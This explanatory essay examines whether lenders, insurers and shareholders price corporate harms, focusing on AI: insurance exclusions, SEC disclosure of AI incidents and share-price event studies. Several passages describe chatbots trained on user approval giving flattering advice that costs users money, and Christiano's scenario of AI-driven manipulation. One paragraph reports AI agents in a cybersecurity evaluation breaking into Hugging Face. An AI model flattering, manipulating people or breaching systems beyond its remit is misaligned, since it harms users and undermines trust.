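This pattern suggests that lenders charge more for harms that could cost them money. Hazardous waste can require an expensive cleanup, and a bank that takes over a contaminated site may become liable for it. Carbon emissions carried no comparable cost in the 1990s.

However, the penalty does not seem to compensate lenders for a higher risk of default. Chava (2018), in *How Does a Firm's Environmental Profile Impact Its Cost of Equity*, reports that environmental concerns predicted neither bankruptcy nor a cut in a firm's credit rating. Fewer banks took part in loans to firms with these concerns, so some lenders may have stayed away to protect their own reputations. Or the banks may have feared liabilities that were too slow or too rare to cause many bankruptcies in eighteen years of data.

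Some estimates for other environmental risks are larger. *Are Banks Concerned about Borrowers Biodiversity Risk* (2025) found that companies that disclosed biodiversity risks in their annual reports paid 30 to 51 basis points more on loans between 2004 and 2019. But these companies probably differ from others in many other ways. Their disclosures also show how exposed they are to these risks, which may have little to do with how much damage they do.

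### Bonds after the Paris Agreement

Chava's comparison cannot show whether a firm's environmental record caused its higher borrowing costs. Seltzer and colleagues came closer by studying a sudden change in expectations after almost every government adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015. The agreement had looked far from certain only weeks earlier. Over the following months, spreads on bonds from the 15 US industries with the highest carbon emissions rose by about 35 basis points relative to other bonds. Credit ratings of heavy emitters and other firms with poor environmental records fell by about half a notch (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−).

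The estimated chance of default rose by 2.3 percentage points. Seltzer and colleagues calculated that greater uncertainty about the value of these businesses accounted for more of the increase than a fall in the value itself. The fall was modest and soon reversed, whereas the uncertainty persisted. Share prices could therefore have barely reacted while lenders had good reason to charge more.

The oil crash of 2014 to 2016 could also explain these results, as it could the carbon premium in shares, but two findings in an earlier version of the paper, Seltzer, Starks and Zhu (2022), count against this because cheap oil would not obviously produce either. Among firms in the high-emission industries, ratings fell by an additional 1.09 notches for those whose plants were in states with strict environmental enforcement. Spreads also partly recovered after the US presidential election of November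 2016, when investors had reason to expect weaker climate rules.

Insurance companies, which invest for the long term, reduced their holdings of these bonds after the agreement. Mutual funds, which tend to have shorter horizons, kept theirs or bought more.

### Long and short maturities

Researchers can use bonds to test whether investors care about distant harm in a way they cannot with shares, because the same borrower often has bonds that mature at different times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a harm will bankrupt a company in year 15 and cost lenders half their money. A ten-year bond will already have been repaid, so its spread should not change. At a discount rate of 5%, the spread on a thirty-year bond should rise by about 16 basis points. If lenders just disliked the company, both spreads would widen.

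Researchers have applied this test to US municipal bonds, which local governments sell to fund projects such as schools. Painter (2020), in *An inconvenient cost*, found that counties at greater risk from rising seas paid more to issue long-term bonds but no more to issue short-term ones. This extra cost grew after the Stern Review, a prominent 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change.

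Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields*, used 18,366 bonds from 238 coastal school districts to compare districts in the same county whose bonds traded in the same month. By 2015, a district with ten percentage points more of its properties exposed to a six-foot rise in sea level paid 5.3 basis points more, about 9% of the average spread. The effect was larger for long bonds than for short bonds from the same district, and the current risk of hurricane flooding did not explain it.

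The two studies disagree about when the market began to price in flood risk. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no significant effect before 2013, by which time scientists' worst-case forecasts had become more severe. When they reanalyzed Painter's data, the effect was largest in 2009 and was negative or statistically insignificant in every year from 2010 to 2016, which suggests that the financial crisis may have produced it. Painter's estimate of 23.4 basis points for each 1% of local output at risk from flooding also seems too large. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues calculate that it implies a loss of about a quarter of the revenue backing the bonds.

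The later estimate is more convincing, and it shows that lenders can price a loss decades away. But anyone can look up which streets a six-foot rise in sea level would flood, and the borrower suffers the damage directly. For a harmful product, lenders would also have to discover the harm and judge whether victims could make the company pay.

Most corporate lenders do not have to look 15 years ahead. The average loan in Chava's sample lasted less than four years, so a typical loan would be repaid long before a harm that cost the company nothing until year 15. The lender still has to worry that bad news will stop the company from refinancing, so it cares about when other lenders will find out about the harm. That may happen long before victims win in court or long after the loan has ended.

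### Lenders who are paid before victims

Bankruptcy law can remove much of a lender's remaining reason to worry about the harm a company causes. A lender with collateral normally gets paid first, up to the value of the collateral, even if nothing remains for the people the company injured. Lenders without collateral usually share what is left with the victims in proportion to their claims.

The table shows what this means for the company with a $100 billion business, $20 billion of debt and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The last column shows the lenders' expected loss spread over a ten-year loan.

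| Who is paid first | Lenders receive | Victims receive | Extra spread needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $20 billion | $80 billion | None |
| Neither | $9.1 billion | $90.9 billion | About 55 basis points |
| Victims | Nothing | $100 billion | About 100 basis points |

Fully secured lenders would have no financial reason to ask whether a firm's product is dangerous. If victims were paid before them, they would have reason to inspect the product before lending.

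Lenders without collateral can charge more for their weaker position, but people harmed by a company cannot, because they never agreed to lend it anything. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, point out that priority rules can therefore shift risk onto people who have no way to adjust. *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that this encourages firms to rely too heavily on secured debt and to give less weight to the interests of people they might harm.

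*A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities* points out that maritime law has long put people with injury claims ahead of secured lenders. The paper uses that history to challenge the usual argument against doing the same elsewhere, which is that credit would become scarcer or more expensive. But a ship is easy to value and seize, so lenders might react differently if a software company's victims came first.

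### Liability insurance as a price on harm

A liability insurer agrees to pay the damages a company owes to other people, up to a limit. If a company has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing a $100 million claim, the insurer needs to charge at least $500,000 a year, plus its costs and a margin for risk. A company that makes its product safer should get a lower premium. The company would then pay for the risk of harm years before anyone sued, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the product.

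Insurance gives a company more reason to take care only if the premium depends on what the company does. If the insurer charges every firm in an industry the same rate, a careless firm pays no more than a careful one, and insurance weakens that reason.

The premium also depends on which year's policy has to pay. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the year, usually as long as the harm happened after an agreed start date. Suppose a chatbot gives ruinous financial advice in 2026 and its users sue in 2036. An occurrence insurer from 2026 would pay, so it should have considered 2036 when it set the premium. A claims-made insurer from 2026 would owe nothing, and the company would need a 2036 policy to be covered. By then, insurers might have seen the problem coming and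 refused to cover it. A claims-made insurer, much like a short-term lender, therefore has less reason to consider harm that surfaces years later.

Slow harms are the hardest to insure because insurers set premiums from past claims, and for years a slow harm produces none. Before the claims arrive, courts and legislatures may change the rules on who has to pay. The claims may also come all at once because the insurer's customers all used the same product, so the insurer cannot offset losses at one company with good results at others.

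For decades, insurers sold occurrence policies, which cover harm that happens during the policy period even if the claim comes much later, at premiums that took little account of asbestos disease. Asbestos and pollution claims under those old policies contributed heavily to losses of about £8 billion at the insurance market Lloyd's of London between 1988 and 1992. In the mid-1980s, US insurers added a broad pollution exclusion to their standard liability policy. They did not introduce a standard exclusion for PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes DuPont's PFOA, until 2023, which was 39 years after DuPont found PFOA in its neighbors' tap water.

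### Exclusions for artificial intelligence

Insurers have moved much faster with AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's exclusion was especially broad, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wordings for many US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while another removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

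Insurers seem to worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by one AI system that caused 10,000 losses at once. An insurer may therefore exclude AI claims without having found a particular product harmful. The exclusion applies to careful and careless users of AI alike, so it gives them no reason to choose a safer system, although each firm then bears more of the cost of its own mistakes.

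Some insurers sell specialist cover instead. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's began offering a policy through the start-up Armilla that pays for losses if an AI tool performs worse than was expected when the cover began. That gives the insurer a reason to test the tool before insuring it. But the policy might not help with a proxy failure, in which measured performance keeps improving while users are harmed.

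The largest AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Shareholders would then bear the cost of harm directly, which should make them more attentive to it.

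### What AI borrowers pay for

Lenders to AI companies in late 2025 and early 2026 seemed to worry mainly about spending and demand. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, paid 9.25% on five-year bonds in May 2025. It was heavily indebted and had earned more than 60% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. The price of insuring the software company Oracle's debt against default more than doubled in the last months of 2025. Analysts blamed its borrowing for data centers and its dependence on OpenAI as a customer.

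In *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, Ren, Feng and Xiao found a similar concern with cash flow in data on Chinese listed companies. Investing in AI in line with the rest of the market was associated with a lower risk of default, while investing more was associated with lower profits and a higher risk of default. The study measured companies' spending on AI, not their liability for harm.

Meta's borrowing shows how little a known harm may matter to lenders. On October 29, 2025, the company warned investors that trials over harm to young users of its social networks might lead to a material loss. The next day it sold $30 billion of bonds, some with 40-year terms, and investors placed orders for about four times that amount. Lenders could buy the bonds even if they expected Meta to lose in court. Its profit in 2024 was $62 billion, so a very large settlement would fall on shareholders and still leave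 enough to repay the bonds.

Even when a lender waits 100 years for repayment, most of the loan's value comes from the early decades. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a 100-year bond in London. At an interest rate of 6%, the first thirty years of interest account for 83% of such a bond's value, so a harm that bankrupted Alphabet after that would put only the remaining 17% at risk.

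## What investors learn about AI harms and how share prices have reacted

Meta's lenders knew about the lawsuits over young users because the company had warned investors about them. Companies rarely warn investors about AI harms that nobody can make them pay for, and they almost never report a particular AI incident. Studies of share prices after AI failures mostly find losses, but they use small samples or indirect measures, and some of the largest AI developers had no listed shares to study. Investors have reacted more visibly to news about AI's capabilities, which can threaten a company's revenue within a few years.

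### What companies have to tell investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the SEC. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. This test is called financial materiality, and a company can be liable for misleading investors about a risk that meets it. But a harm to other people meets the test only if it might cost the company a significant amount of money.

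A broader standard, impact materiality, would also require companies to report the harm they do to other people, whether or not it threatens profits. European sustainability rules combine the two standards, an approach called double materiality. Defenders of the financial test reply that serious harms eventually lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will want to know about them. DuPont's pollution did lead to such losses, but only decades later, so an executive who applied the test honestly in 1984 could have concluded that the contaminated tap water was not material.

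The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a business research group cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The AI risk companies mention most often is damage to their reputation, which 38% cite, according to National Law Review.

### Which AI incidents appear in company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies disclose the kinds of AI harm that actually occur. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels closely matched a human's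 on samples of 100.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The company never disclosed that type of risk in half of these cases, disclosed it both before and after in 45%, and disclosed it only afterwards in 5%.

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, threatening their revenue, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

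Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Disclosure of most other harms has improved quickly, but companies still disclose almost nothing about these harms to society.

| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, earlier period | Never disclosed, recent period |
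|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use and employment | 76% (before 2024) | 30% (since 2024) |
| Information ecosystem, democracy and distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. Companies had disclosed 1% of the harms to society in advance, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

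The most likely explanation is that nobody can make the company pay for these harms. Someone rejected for a job by an algorithm can sue the employer, but no individual has a clear legal claim when the quality of public information declines. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. Many of these incidents involved deepfake advertisements and similar content on social networks, which US law largely shields from liability for what other people post.

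A larger company can also do more harm before the law requires it to tell investors. A $500 million loss is 0.6% of the value of the $80 billion company in the earlier examples, but about 0.01% of the value of a $4 trillion company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even though some of those incidents harmed the companies themselves.

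When companies do disclose a risk, they often describe only the danger to themselves. The study found 383 incidents of AI errors, malfunctions and other safety failures where the company had disclosed that type of risk. In 245 of them, the company had warned only of harm to itself.

Reliance on bad advice is the type of risk closest to the proxy failure described earlier, in which a chatbot wins its users' approval with flattering advice that costs them money. Allmendinger and colleagues include it in their category of overreliance and unsafe use. Tesla warns investors about accidents with its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclose little about the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

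Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A company that never mentioned a harm may have expected to pay nothing, in which case it told investors all that the law requires. It may instead have faced a real cost, in which case its shares were overpriced.

### General warnings and particular events

Even the 50% figure overstates how much companies disclose, because it counts general warnings as disclosure. Almost half of the valid matches are based on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An investor who reads that AI "may produce inaccurate results" can't tell from that whether it already has.

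Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies from one of the same databases, then searched the company's filings over the year after each incident for a mention of that incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
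| Only general language about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Of the 278 cases with only general language, 84 had language that matched both the technology and the harm. The two studies have nearly the same results where they measure the same thing. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported 1.7% of incidents.

The companies that did report an incident had usually lost money or faced legal action. Zillow took charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm's price estimates. The algorithm mainly harmed Zillow itself, so the company had a strong reason to notice the harm and a legal duty to account for it. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its driverless taxi company. By contrast, Chincholikar and Chawla looked at 70 cases of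 misinformation and harmful content and 57 errors by generative AI, and found that companies had reported neither the incident nor any legal action over it in any of them.

Companies reported 4.8% of severe incidents, including related legal action, and 1.9% of limited ones. The study did not detect an effect of severity, but it had only seven reported cases. To have a good chance of detecting a gap, it would have needed a reporting rate of about 13% for severe incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that unreported incidents are not evidence of lawbreaking, since many were probably too small to be material.

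Regulators have focused more on exaggerated claims about AI than on failures to disclose its harms. In 2025 the SEC brought several actions against companies and advisers that had exaggerated what their AI could do, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*. Exaggeration misleads investors directly, so policing it fits the SEC's purpose better than policing harms to other people.

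### What happened when mines had to report injuries

Most of these incidents are already public, but a study of US mines suggests that repeating them in financial filings could still have an effect. A 2010 law required mining companies that report to the SEC to include their safety records in those reports, although the records were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen and three co-authors (2017) compared the mines these companies owned with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Injuries and safety violations fell at the mines covered by the law. Share prices and mutual fund holdings also responded, which suggests that investors had not been paying attention to the website.

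A similar rule for AI might have a similar effect. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies file within days of an important event and already use to report material cyberattacks. But a mine injury has a date, a place and an employer, and a regulator was already counting such injuries. No one keeps comparable records of chatbot users who made worse decisions over several years, and an incident-reporting rule would not cover that kind of harm if it never produced an incident.

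The proposal also depends on companies having to report to the SEC, which large private firms can avoid. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. Many of those were frauds and other misuse by people the databases do not name.

### Share prices after the release of ChatGPT

If an event makes AI risks more obvious, researchers don't need to wait for an incident to test whether investors price those risks. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) use the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as such an event. They argue that the release made investors more aware of what AI could do and how it could go wrong, for example through data breaches, discrimination or false information.

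In their model, a company's chance of an AI disaster in a given year is

p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)².

Here z is how much the company uses AI and s is how well it manages social risks, such as those to customers' privacy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the chance that remains whatever the company does, and η is how dangerous AI is in careless hands. Because (1 − s) is squared, the chance rises steeply as management gets worse. The loss from a disaster is also larger at a careless company:

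loss = ξ₀ + ν(1 − s).

Suppose p₀ is 1%, η is 10%, ξ₀ is $2 billion and ν is $4 billion. The table shows the expected annual loss for four companies.

| | Careful company (s = 0.9) | Careless company (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses little AI (z = 0.1) | $24 million | $72 million |
| Uses a lot of AI (z = 0.8) | $26 million | $236 million |

Heavy use of AI barely changes the expected loss at the careful company but more than triples it at the careless one. In the model, investors subtract the expected loss from future profits and require a higher return for the chance of a disaster. Shares in careless companies that used a lot of AI should therefore have fallen most when ChatGPT led investors to raise their estimates of η and ν.

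Ceccarelli and Wang measured s with ESG ratings from before the release. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the fifth of companies with the worst ratings had an average CAR of −2.9%, compared with about 1% for the fifth with the best ratings. The relationship between ratings and CARs was much stronger among the 17% of companies most exposed to AI. Of the three parts of the ratings, only the social part mattered, and within it the scores for privacy and data security had a strong effect.

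Option prices moved in the same direction. A put option pays out if a share falls below a set price, so it works as insurance against a crash. Over the following month, insurance against very large falls became relatively more expensive for companies with poor ratings. Analysts' profit forecasts changed similarly for companies with good and poor ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to require a higher return for the risk of an AI disaster, rather than expecting lower profits.

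### How far the ChatGPT evidence goes

The study leaves out technology companies because investors would have changed their view of those companies' growth at the same time. The results therefore concern banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI and don't show how investors value the risks at companies that develop it.

The event window also contains other important news. On the day of the release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signaled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 jumped about 3%. New inflation figures came out on December 13, and the Federal Reserve raised rates on December 14, the last day of the window. Ceccarelli and Wang control for companies' size, debt and sensitivity to the market, which should remove part of the effect of this news. But every company in the study has the same event date, so any other news that affected poorly rated companies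 differently would look like a reaction to ChatGPT.

The link with AI exposure is the best answer to this objection, since there is no obvious reason why interest rates would hurt careless companies more if they used AI. But the link does not appear in option prices, where insurance against a crash became more expensive for poorly rated companies whether or not they used much AI. Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that option data are too noisy to show it.

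ESG ratings are an indirect measure of how well a company would handle AI. They contain some relevant information, since companies with better ratings before the release had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches over the next two years. The results also hold with ratings from two other agencies. But a privacy rating measures how well a company protects its data, and a company that does this well could still give customers bad advice.

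A more basic problem is that the model has investors demand a higher return for the risk of a disaster at a single company, which they could avoid by holding shares in many companies. They would have reason to demand it if AI disasters were likely to hit many companies at once, perhaps because the companies all used the same system, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

The later returns were also too large to fit the explanation. From January 2023 to December 2024, a portfolio that bought poorly rated companies with high AI exposure and shorted well-rated ones gained about 55%. The same strategy gained only about 16% among companies with low AI exposure. After adjustment for known risk factors, the high-exposure portfolio earned an extra 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or more than 20% a year. At that rate, it would take about ten weeks to make up a 4% fall. If investors had required such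 a return from the start, the shares should have fallen much further when ChatGPT came out.

Perhaps these companies had unexpectedly good news in 2023 and 2024, or investors had feared disasters that did not happen. Ceccarelli and Wang rely on the contrast between the two portfolios rather than the size of the gain, because only 211 companies had high AI exposure and the portfolio holds just the best- and worst-rated of them.

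They also examined the sudden removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which press reports linked to disagreements over safety. Shares of companies in the worst-rated fifth trailed those of companies in the middle by 0.8 percentage points over three days, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Again, ratings mattered more at companies that used a lot of AI. But Altman's removal also made people doubt whether OpenAI would survive, which would worry its business customers even if they never thought about safety.

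The evidence suggests that investors can price the risk of a sudden AI failure at companies that use the technology. It is less informative about harm that builds up slowly, because every harm in the model is a single disaster that happens on a particular date.

### Share prices after AI failures

Event studies of AI failures measure how investors react to actual harm. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by threats to safety, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment.

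That order is roughly what we would expect if investors punish harm to trading partners more than harm to outsiders, because wrong answers mostly hurt customers, while people whom an algorithm treats unfairly are often not customers. But the ranking is much less certain than the overall loss, because 120 failures make only 30 per type on average. If shares have daily noise of 2%, a researcher could distinguish two groups of 30 only if their average losses on a single day differed by about 1 percentage point.

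Chinchankar (2022), an undergraduate thesis, looked at ten US technology companies after news that their AI was biased and found no consistent abnormal return. This also fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence because a study of ten companies, with one event each and the same 2% noise, would detect a true loss of 1% only about a third of the time.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report the largest estimated loss, an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21% after AI incidents. This is close to the first-day loss when the SEC's accounting fraud cases came to light. But the average covers only five US financial companies, so one extreme loss could account for most of it. For example, losses of 3% at four companies and 93% at the fifth would give the same average.

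Companies with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other financial firms. The incidents may have caused these problems, or companies already in trouble may have been more likely to have incidents. Shares in the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days, or about $100 million for an $80 billion company. These findings don't measure what a typical bank would lose when its chatbot makes a mistake.

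A 2026 study by Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland and two co-authors, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices moved less after AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors who had read the warning may have priced in part of the loss. Company size could also explain the result, because eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents involving a type of risk that companies disclosed, and large companies' shares react less to any single failure.

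All these studies start from failures that made the news. The publication bias in research on financial crime probably affects this field too. A share-price loss of 1% or 2% would be in line with research on other corporate failures, but nobody has yet used a large enough sample to estimate the effect with confidence.

### Developers without listed shares

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Tesla all develop AI and have listed shares. Allmendinger and colleagues studied SEC-registered companies' filings through September 30, 2026, a group that did not yet include OpenAI or Anthropic. Their absence matters because OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic made a securities filing on November 2, which Fortune used to report the company's third-quarter results.

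No share price could therefore directly reflect one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

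Shares in OpenAI's listed backers are a poor substitute for shares in OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. Microsoft was worth around $4 trillion, so the stake made up about 3.4% of its value. If bad news cut OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's shares should fall by about 0.3%.

Random daily movements would hide a fall that small. If Microsoft's unexplained movements are about 1% a day, an event study could detect only a loss of around 2% ($80 billion) or more. OpenAI would have to lose almost 60% of its value in a day to cause a loss that large. Microsoft also sells computing power to OpenAI and competes with it, so the same news could help or hurt Microsoft's own business.

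A private company's valuation changes when it raises money, but funding rounds are months apart. Each new valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last one, including sales growth, new models and shifts in market sentiment. If an investor demanded a lower price because of a safety failure, outsiders could not separate that effect from the others.

### Reactions to news about what AI can do

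Investors react quickly to AI news that threatens a company's income. In early February 2026, Anthropic released a tool that reviews contracts and does other legal work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell after the announcement (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026, *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*).

Later that month, Anthropic promoted its AI as a way to modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares of IBM, which earns money from the machines that run such programs, had their steepest one-day fall since 2000. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured the effect on the share prices of 31 companies around February 24. Eight companies that maintain or modernize old systems fell an average of 6.4% over three days, relative to a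 group of software and infrastructure companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6%, although cheaper modernization should eventually help them.

Almost all of the 6.4% loss came on February 23, the day before Gong's event date. Measured from February 24, the loss was 0.9%. As with accounting fraud, using a date that is one day late can miss most of the reaction. Gong also focused on this event partly because it separated the groups of companies most clearly, so the result overstates how strongly investors usually react to such announcements. The same eight companies lost 2.2% after another Anthropic announcement in January.

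A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), finds smaller effects. It uses data from 2024 to April 2026 to identify companies whose shares tend to rise when global AI use rises. When a leading developer released a new model, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level.

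These numbers are not directly comparable with the losses after AI failures, because the companies, dates and methods differ. But there is a good reason for capability news to move share prices more. If a new tool can do a software company's work at half the price, investors can expect the company's sales to fall within the few years they seem to consider carefully. A harm to users or outsiders reduces profits only after it becomes known and someone makes the company pay.

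### When AI news moves the whole index

An event study works only if the news about a company doesn't affect the rest of the market. AI companies now make up so much of the stock market, and have so much in common, that news about one of them can move the index used as the benchmark.

If the news truly changes a company's share price by x and moves the index by m, an event study with the company's beta, β, will measure

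x − βm.

Suppose a chatbot developer with a beta of 1.2 falls 5% on news that its product harms users. Investors conclude that competing chatbots probably have the same fault, so other AI companies also fall 5%. Together with the developer, these companies make up 40% of the market index, so the index falls 2%. An event study would then attribute 2.4% of the developer's fall to the market, leaving an abnormal return of −2.6%, about half the true loss. A researcher who used an index of AI companies as the benchmark might find no loss.

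An event study can also overstate a firm's loss. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 when it announced delays to its next generation of chips. Shares in its competitor AMD rose. That rise would have lifted an index that included AMD, so an event study using the index would have predicted a higher return for Intel and overstated its loss. The same problem would arise if investors expected one chatbot's failure to send its users to a competitor.

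Gong's estimates may be distorted in this way, because the benchmark consists of seven companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, that AI could also affect. Over the three days around February 24, trading in those companies' shares averaged about a quarter above normal, almost as large an increase as for the companies that service old systems. If the news also lowered the benchmark companies' share prices, the true loss at the service companies was larger than 6.4%.

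Researchers can remove the affected companies from the index, use a broader benchmark or measure price changes in the minutes after the news. Each remedy requires them to judge which companies the news affected. This is fairly easy when two chipmakers compete for the same customers, but much harder when the news concerns a method that every developer uses, such as training a chatbot on its users' approval. The more widely developers share a fault, the more of the loss researchers using an event study will count as an ordinary fall in the market.

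## Whether investors would mark down an AI company for a slow proxy failure

If every leading developer trained its chatbot on users' approval and the chatbots' advice slowly got worse, investors would still see satisfied users and rising sales for years. They would have a financial reason to pay less for the shares only if they expected someone to trace the harm to a developer and make that developer pay fairly soon. The nearest precedent is Meta, whose share price reacted much more to news about how much people used its social networks than to evidence that the networks harmed users. An AI company's shares would probably react similarly, unless the bad advice hurt business customers who measure their results or people who could sue.

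### Christiano's worry about measurable goals

The worry about slow proxy failure comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how advanced AI could go wrong gradually. Trial and error works well for a goal that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result in time to learn from it. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the goals we can measure and the ones we care about. For instance, people could report being more satisfied with life without their lives getting better.

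Christiano expects companies to serve consumers well at first, as measured by profit. Later, he writes, pursuing profit "mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." He expects shareholders to grow richer as profits rise, and sometimes to try to use the money to change the world. But he thinks they will eventually achieve little, because their advisers will "manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact."

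That passage is about what investors achieve with their profits, not whether their shares are overpriced. The companies in the story do make more money, so a high share price would be correct. There might also be no news to move the price. Christiano doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails," and without such a point an event study has no date to test.

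Christiano did not consider this the most likely future, and expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Others questioned whether the story was plausible. Donald Hobson replied that a system that learns by trial and error would have to cause several public outcries before it learned which harms people notice. For example, if a system meant to reduce crime made crime report forms longer, people would soon realize what it was doing. Carl Shulman argued that a slow decline would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo damage such as that caused by Facebook's pursuit of clicks, and people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose almost all control.

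According to *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, the economist Robin Hanson sees the scenario as essentially an agency problem, like hiring a lawyer who runs up the bill. Economists call the cost to the client "agency rents," and clients can limit it by monitoring the lawyer or hiring a different one. These remedies help whoever hires the agent, but when a chatbot serves its maker at the user's expense, the maker's shareholders collect the rents and have no reason to object until the user finds out.

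### Meta and its engagement-ranked feeds

Facebook, now called Meta, has long ranked the posts in users' feeds partly by how likely people are to respond to them. Clicks, comments and time spent roughly measure whether people find the service worthwhile, but people also respond to posts that upset them.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would show more posts from friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more. The shares fell 4.5% the next day, although the wider market rose. Investors apparently cared about the lost time and gave little weight to any benefit to users.

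In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that some of Facebook's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. According to a 2019 internal slide that the newspaper also quoted, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook disputed the newspaper's interpretation of the research.

| Date | News | Share price that day |
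|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2018 | Facebook expects people to spend less time on its site | −4.5% |
| September 14, 2021 | First report on the Instagram research | Almost unchanged |
| October 4, 2021 | The source of the documents has appeared on television the night before | −4.9% |
| February 3, 2022 | Daily users fall and the sales forecast is weak | −26% |
| October 24, 2023 | States sue over harm to young users | −0.5% |
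| August 26, 2026 | Meta settles with the states | About +1% |

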